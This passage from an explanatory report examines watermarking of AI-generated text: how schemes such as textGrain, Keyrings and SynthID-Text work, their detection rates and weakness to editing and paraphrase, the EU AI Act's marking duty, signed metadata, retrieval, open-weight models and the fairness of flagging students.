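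Facts and arithmetic are therefore hard to mark. After "2+2=", a model has almost no choice about what to write next. Code is less clear-cut. Aaronson expects most code to have plenty of entropy, since programmers can name variables freely and solve the same small problem in several ways. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (Tsur, Long and colleagues, 2025) treats coding as a particularly difficult case. *How good is post hoc watermarking with language model rephrasing* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues) reports strong results on books and Wikipedia articles but weaker ones on code, where changing a word can break the program.

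Meta's measurements support the more cautious view. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, its distortion-free watermark, TextSeal2, was detectable in 91% of 200-token answers to everyday questions. The figure was 55% for short Python programs, even with 256 tokens, and 41% for competition mathematics with 2,048 tokens. Code can therefore carry a watermark, but detecting it reliably takes a much longer sample.

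Proofreading also leaves a model little choice of words. A model that corrects a few commas in a 500-word essay copies nearly every token from the draft, so it can add little watermark signal. Heavier editing leaves more signal, but the detector can't tell whose ideas the essay contains. Xiang Li, first author of the technical report on OpenAI's watermark, acknowledges this in an interview with 樊 (2026), *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, explaining that the test measures a statistical relation between words and a key and takes no account of which sentences matter. A watermark therefore doesn't solve the problem that permitted editing poses for detectors.

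### textGrain and its entropy budget

OpenAI released its watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. It is distortion-free but keeps some of the variety that Aaronson's rule removes. In Li's example, the model is completing the sentence "The weather today is …" and gives "warm" and "cold" equal chances. Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. The two words remain equally likely when averaged over all keys, but any single key favors one of them without determining the choice.

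The entropy budget limits how far the key may tilt the choice. An even choice between two words has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 70/30 choice has about 0.88 bits, so the key in Li's example removes 12% of the entropy. Aaronson's rule removes all of it. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, state the constraint formally:

information shared by the key's randomness and the token ≤ β × entropy of the token

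The budget β is a number between 0 and 1. At each step, the software groups the vocabulary into blocks and uses the key to score them. It shifts probability towards high-scoring blocks as far as β allows, then draws the token with fresh randomness. A larger β makes the watermark easier to detect but the answers less varied.

With a target false positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's detector caught about 80% of 200-token psychology passages (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of 400-token ones, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI describes its detection rates for mathematics as "substantially lower". It also says textGrain matched or beat the other methods it tried, including SynthID-Text, but gives no figures.

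In December 2026, the French company Mistral published a rival. Its method, described in Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, builds on Aaronson's rule and restores variety by holding several sets of keys and picking one at random for each request. TextOrca is the detector. These are the companies' results on unedited text:

| Watermark | Who tested it | Material | Tokens | False positive target | Detection rate |
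|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| textGrain | OpenAI | Psychology passages | 200 | 1% | About 80% |
| textGrain | OpenAI | Psychology passages | 400 | 1% | About 95% |
| textGrain, rebuilt by Meta | Meta | Answers to everyday questions | 200 | 0.1% | 89% |
| TextSeal2 | Meta | Answers to everyday questions | 200 | 0.1% | 91% |
| Keyrings | Mistral | Output of Mistral's ML4 | 256 | 0.1% | 91–95% |

Mistral's numbers look much better than OpenAI's, since its false positive target is ten times stricter. But Meta's version of textGrain also did better than OpenAI's own version at the same length and with the stricter target. Meta used a small open-weight model, different questions and possibly a different budget, so the test conditions seem to matter at least as much as the method. Mistral compared methods under the same conditions and found Keyrings ahead of textGrain, TextSeal2 and SynthID-Text.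 Each company's tests put its own watermark first or close to it, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence than any of these rankings.

How a company runs its model also affects the watermark signal. In speculative decoding, a common way to save time, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. When the large model rejects a draft token, it substitutes its own, which must also carry the watermark. In Meta's tests, where tokens added by the large model made up 37% of the text, detection of SynthID-Text fell from 89% to 50%. Detection of TextSeal2, which Meta designed for this purpose, fell only from 91% to 89%. Textgrain's own procedure reached 84%, but generation was slightly less efficient. Meta chose the set-up for SynthID-Text, so the 50% may not apply to Gemini.

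### How much editing a watermark survives

OpenAI also tested textGrain on 400-token texts after replacing some words with synonyms. iMagazine's *OpenAI znakuje tekst w ChatGPT pod unijny bat* (2026) and 樊 both report the results:

| Words replaced | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 25% | 17% |

The starting rate is a little below the 95% for psychology passages of the same length, so the two tests probably used different texts.

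The drop is steep because one edit affects several tokens. The software uses the preceding tokens to set the pattern, so replacing a word also scrambles the signal in the words just after it. Suppose the pattern for each token depends on the three tokens before it, as in Meta's tests. A token keeps its signal only if it and those three all survive. With 10% of tokens replaced at random, 0.9⁴, or about two-thirds, of the signal remains. With 25% replaced, 0.75⁴, or about one-third, remains. If the detection rate starts at 92%, with a 1% false positive rate, a rough calculation predicts that it will fall to about 55% with 10% of tokens replaced and 13% with 25% replaced. OpenAI's results are somewhat better but show a similar decline.

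A watermark can survive more editing in a longer text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a 1,000-token text with the strict version of the watermark, which makes every token green. Someone who knew the lists could change 200 tokens and turn at most 400 red, because each change can also affect the next token. The remaining 600 green tokens would still give z ≈ 6.3. This is a favourable case, since the softer watermarks that companies use start with a much smaller surplus of green tokens.

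Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that textGrain is harder to detect than Aaronson's scheme in some heavily edited texts. They consider a text of n tokens in which a fraction n^(−p) still carries the watermark and the model's uncertainty about each token is about n^(−q). For very long texts, detection is possible in principle if

- p + q < 1/2 for textGrain, in its basic form
- 2p + q < 1 for Aaronson's scheme

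If n = 10,000 and q = 0.4, the model is about 97% sure of each token. Ignoring constant factors, textGrain then needs about 40% of the tokens to keep their signal, while Aaronson's scheme needs only about 6%. If q = 0, the model stays uncertain however long the text is, and the two schemes have the same requirement. textGrain's disadvantage therefore matters more for predictable text, such as code, than for ordinary prose. It comes from how textGrain divides up its choices, not from the entropy budget itself. In Meta's tests with random word substitutions, textGrain held up as well as TextSeal2.

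Paraphrasing a whole text damages its watermark much more than scattered edits do. Sander and colleagues found that a paraphrase by another language model removed almost every watermark they tested. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with "significant limitations", and Li expects textGrain to work mainly against people who copy and paste without editing. The absence of a detected watermark is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the text. At a detection rate of 17%, a negative result is nearly as likely for a marked text as for an unmarked one.

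### Whether every watermark can be removed

One possible remedy is to put the signal in a text's meaning instead of its exact words. Aaronson thinks recent work on these "semantic" watermarks is promising, though it offers no theoretical guarantees. An impossibility theorem suggests that even semantic watermarks can't be completely secure.

Zhang, Barak and colleagues (2023) proved the theorem in *Watermarks in the Sand*. They call a watermark strong if nobody with limited computing power can remove it without clearly lowering the quality of the text. The theorem rests on three assumptions about the person trying to remove it:

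- They can judge whether a text is a good answer to the prompt.
- They can make small changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving its quality.
- A manageable number of such changes can lead from one good answer to practically any other.

If all three assumptions hold, no strong watermark exists. The result applies even if the provider keeps the key and the method secret, and it covers semantic watermarks as well as token-based ones. The first two assumptions become easier to accept as models improve, because judging and revising a text is often easier than writing it. The third is harder to defend, because good answers may fall into separate groups, with no easy way to get from one group to another without passing through bad answers.

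*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumptions. Every text examined still had traces of the original after hundreds of small changes, which counts against the third assumption. Automated quality judges were right only 77% of the time, which counts against the first. Attempts to remove the watermark succeeded 26% of the time, but only 10% after human reviewers excluded texts whose quality had dropped.

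These results show that the theorem's assumptions poorly described the tools available in 2025, though better models could change that. They don't refute the theorem itself, which applies only if its assumptions hold. The results also concern removal by many small changes, whereas a single paraphrase defeated nearly all the token-based watermarks in Meta's tests. The dispute therefore matters more for future semantic watermarks than for the ones companies use now.

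## Marking laws, signed metadata and open-weight models

A watermark is useful only if the provider turns it on, and OpenAI left its own off for years. Aaronson devised his scheme at OpenAI in 2022. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had a working watermark for ChatGPT, and OpenAI then confirmed the report, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector but won't release it* (2024).

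One reason for the delay was commercial. In a global survey that OpenAI commissioned, people favoured an AI detection tool by four to one. But van der Watt reports in *OpenAI hesitant to release accurate ChatGPT text detector* that nearly a third of ChatGPT users said in an internal survey that a text detector would put them off. The question was hypothetical, so the answers don't show how many users would have left. Still, a company that marks its text while its rivals don't has reason to worry about losing users.

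OpenAI gave other reasons in an August update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It described its watermark as highly accurate, even against some paraphrasing, but "trivial" to get around by translating the text, rewording it with another model, or asking ChatGPT to put a symbol between all the words and then deleting the symbols. The last method works because the software sets the pattern for each token from the tokens just before it. If the model writes "The @ weather @ today", it chooses "today" after an "@". Once the symbols are gone, "today" follows "weather", and the detector checks it against the wrong pattern.

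OpenAI also worried that a watermark could stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in English as a second language. This differs from the false flags that some detectors give such writers, because the watermark correctly identifies AI-generated text. If a student drafts an essay and has ChatGPT rewrite it in better English, the result is mostly ChatGPT's words and carries the watermark, whether or not the school allows this kind of help.

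The law had changed by the time OpenAI released textGrain in October 2026, but most of these problems remained. textGrain's detection rate falls to 17% after someone replaces a quarter of the words.

### The European duty

Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way, so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December. Companies outside the EU must also comply if people in the EU use their systems' output, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Garina, 2026, *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*). Separately, anyone who publishes deepfakes or AI-written text about matters of public interest must visibly label them. Text needs no label if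 a person has reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility for it.

The Act doesn't prescribe a method, but the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* sets one out. Independent experts drafted the code, which was published in June 2026. Companies that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance, while others must show in some other way that they meet the same legal duty.

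For images, audio and video, the Code generally requires two layers of marking, such as signed metadata and a watermark. Plain text needs only one because it can't carry metadata, according to the law firm Freshfields' summary, *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). Providers must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens but may leave shorter text unmarked. At about 200 tokens, OpenAI's detector caught about 80% of psychology passages, so a company can follow the Code and still miss about one in five texts of that length, even before anyone edits them.

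By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the section for providers, according to the European Commission. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Amazon, xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

With so many providers, anyone who finds a suspicious text has to know whom to ask. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies running the same open model, each with its own key. A reader would have to try a hundred detectors. This would also multiply the errors. If each detector has a false positive rate of 1% and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one wrongly flags an unmarked text is

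1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

To keep the overall false positive rate at about 1%, each detector would need a rate of about 0.01%, and it would then miss more marked texts.

The Code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. They can build a shared detector, agree on a common way to route queries, embed a public "signpost" that indicates which detector to use, or use another method that works equally well. A signpost would avoid the multiplied errors because a reader would run only one test, but in plain text it would have to survive copying and editing, as the watermark must. A shared service that tries every key would be more convenient, but it would still need the stricter thresholds.

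### Who marks text and who can check it

The three best-known deployments differ in where they apply:

| Provider | Text it marks | Who can use the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Output of supported Claude models, worldwide | Eligible organisations and selected business customers, by application |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex for eligible users in the EU; optional for API customers anywhere | Approved researchers and expert organisations, case by case |
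| Google | Most of its AI-generated text | Early testers when its detection portal launched in 2025 |

Anthropic watermarks Claude's text with a version of Google's SynthID-Text. The company says in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) that it marks text worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to one region. Users can't turn the watermark off, according to *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Google was marking text before the law required it, and Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text* reports that Google already marks most of the text its models generate.

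OpenAI chose a narrower, regional rollout, which it described as a way to learn from real use, Rijo reports. An American student's ChatGPT essay therefore carries no watermark by default, and a negative result from OpenAI's detector is almost no evidence of who wrote it. Developers who use OpenAI's models through the API, the interface for other companies' software, must turn on the watermark themselves.

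More models came under the duty when the grace period ended on 2 December. In November, Anthropic listed several older models, including Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, with only partial support for marking. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks for every model in its table, even Opus 3. But for six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks tokens. At the lowest setting, a model always picks the most likely token, which leaves no random choice for a watermark to use.

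On 2 December, Aaronson said he was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public lacked effective detection tools, according to Byrne's *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise …* (2026).

OpenAI says it is keeping its text detector off the public web because of missed watermarks and false positives. Restricting access also improves security, because anyone who can query a detector freely can edit a marked text and retest it until the flag disappears. They can also learn which word choices raise the score and use them to make someone else's writing look machine-made. But the restriction keeps out most people who want to check a text, such as an editor with one suspicious submission.

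The Code limits how far companies can restrict access to detection. Detection must in principle be free, and Freshfields lists groups that must always have free access without volume limits, including regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and civil society organisations. Anthropic's list of eligible organisations is similar and adds educational ones, so a university can apply. OpenAI's "approved researchers and expert organizations" sounds narrower. Whether case-by-case approval is enough will depend on how the authorities that enforce the Act interpret the duty.

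### Signed records and stored outputs

OpenAI's public checking tool works for images and audio but not for text. It can check an image for a watermark and for a signed record in the C2PA format, an open standard that camera makers and photo-editing companies also use.

A C2PA record lists the tool that made a file and the edits that followed. The software that makes the file computes a short digital fingerprint of the content and signs both the record and the fingerprint with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature with the corresponding public key, and if someone alters the file afterwards, the fingerprint no longer matches. This check involves no statistical threshold, which is why OpenAI describes signed metadata as having no false positives. Watermark detection does produce false positives, and even a low rate leads to many errors when many texts are checked.

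C2PA's record is easily lost because it is attached to the file, not embedded in the content. Resizing an image, converting it to another format or taking a screenshot can destroy the record, as OpenAI acknowledges in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). The Code requires signatories to keep existing metadata where they can when their systems transform someone's file, according to IPTC's *EU AI Transparency Code of Practice June 2026* (2026). But copying a paragraph from a chat window into a word processor transfers only the characters, so C2PA can't show where a pasted essay came from. It can show where a signed report came from if the reader has the original file.

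Another alternative, retrieval, needs no mark. The provider stores everything its model writes and searches the store for a match when someone submits a text. Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues proposed this in 2023, in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. Their search compares meaning as well as wording, so it can find the original of a paraphrase. With 15 million stored outputs and a false positive rate of 1%, it caught between 80% and 97% of paraphrased texts, depending on the setting. Krishna's team also built a paraphrasing model that lowered DetectGPT's detection rate from about 70% to 5% at the same false positive rate.

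This is much better than today's token-based watermarks perform after a full paraphrase. But 15 million outputs is a small store. ChatGPT was receiving about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, so it would produce that many answers in under ten minutes. A larger store would contain more texts that resemble a given human essay by coincidence, especially on a common homework question, so the provider would have to raise the similarity threshold.

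The privacy risk is harder to avoid. The provider would have to keep answers about people's health, legal troubles and unpublished work, even after users had deleted them. The search tool could also leak information, since anyone who guessed roughly what a private answer contained could submit the guess and see if it matched. Watermarking doesn't require such an archive, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's watermarks don't identify the user.

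### China, California and Washington

China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, rely on labels and metadata. Providers must show users a notice or symbol with AI-generated text, either in the text or in the interface around it, and must put a hidden label in the metadata of files. The rules encourage watermarks but don't require them. Online platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label and tell readers when they find one. Users can ask for output without the visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it and the provider keeps a record for at least six months. For plain text, these labels are easier to remove than a statistical watermark, because a user can delete the notice and copying the words leaves the metadata behind. Their advantage is that any reader can see the notice without a key.

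California's SB 942, signed in 2024, requires large AI providers to offer a free detection tool and to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio. It doesn't cover text. A 2025 amendment moved its start date to 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU duty. OpenAI supported AB 3211, a broader California bill on watermarking and provenance, but the bill failed in 2024 without a final vote in the state Senate.

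US federal law does not require watermarks on AI text. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to prepare guidance on watermarking, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his administration's policy of light regulation. When American users get watermarked text, as they do from Claude, it is largely a side effect of European law.

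### Models that anyone can run

Any duty on providers is harder to apply to open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. The watermarks that companies use today are added by the software that draws each token from the model's probabilities, which is separate from the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Whoever runs the model chooses that software. They may be able to remove the watermark by changing one line of a settings file, or they can install ordinary software that doesn't add one.

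The EU AI Act applies to open-source developers. The Apache Software Foundation's *EU AI Act and copyright* identifies Article 50 as the provision most relevant to the foundation's contributors. A company that sells a chatbot built on DeepSeek's model in the EU must also mark its output. But a student who runs the same model on a laptop can produce unmarked essays, and regulators are unlikely to notice. The student can also use the model to paraphrase marked text from Claude or ChatGPT, so unmarked open models weaken other companies' watermarks.

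Researchers have proposed putting the watermark in the weights instead. In one approach, the developer trains a model on watermarked text until it produces the pattern even with ordinary sampling software. The main drawback is that further training on unmarked text can gradually remove the pattern.

Another approach makes small secret changes to the part of the model that scores each possible next token, so that some tokens become slightly more likely everywhere. A detector that knows the changes checks whether a text contains too many of the favoured tokens. In experiments on two models from 2022, the strongest attack lowered the detection rate to 50% only by reducing the quality of the text to zero out of 100. But the mathematical guarantee assumes that the attacker doesn't already know how to produce good text without the marked model. That assumption looks weak now that people can download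 capable unmarked models, and developers can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

Starting in January 2027, a 2025 amendment to California's SB 942 prohibits websites that host AI models for download from knowingly offering systems that lack the required disclosures. The rule doesn't apply to language models that produce only text, because SB 942 doesn't cover text, and it wouldn't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

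### Whether marking is worth it

Supporters of watermarking consider it useful even if some people evade it. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* describes a realistic goal as making evasion harder, so that most AI-generated content from popular models is identifiable, but expects watermarks to be of limited use when the stakes are high. Anthropic reports that its watermark generates no extra tokens and has a negligible effect on speed. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, experts have also rejected complaints that it makes Claude write worse. Many people who misuse chatbots copy and paste the output unchanged, and checkers with access to the detector can catch most of them if the text is long enough.

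The main objection is about whose writing gets marked. Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) likens the mark to a badge of shame. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, complains that a proofread email gets a mark, although the Act exempts proofreading, while a fully AI-written article may need no visible label. The complaint about proofreading is overstated, because light proofreading leaves little or no detectable watermark, as Anthropic also points out. But Claude chooses every word of a translation, so someone who writes a report in Polish and has Claude translate it into English gets a fully marked text, which the detector can't distinguish from a report that Claude made up.

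Suppose 130 students hand in text that carried a watermark when the model produced it. Sixty cheated by copying and pasting, 40 cheated and then paraphrased the text with an unmarked model, and 30 had permission to use AI for translation. If the detector catches 95% of intact watermarks and none of the paraphrased ones, it flags about 57 of the students who copied and pasted and 28 or 29 of those who had permission. A third of the flagged students did nothing wrong, but they are not false positives in the technical sense because their text did carry a watermark.

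If word then spreads and 40 of the students who copied start paraphrasing too, the detector flags only about 19 cheats and the same 28 or 29 permitted users, so 60% of the flags fall on students who followed the rules. Honest users have no reason to remove a watermark, so as evasion becomes common, a larger share of the marked texts will come from them. A school could avoid punishing them by asking how a student used AI before treating a mark as misconduct, but it would still miss the 80 students who paraphrased.
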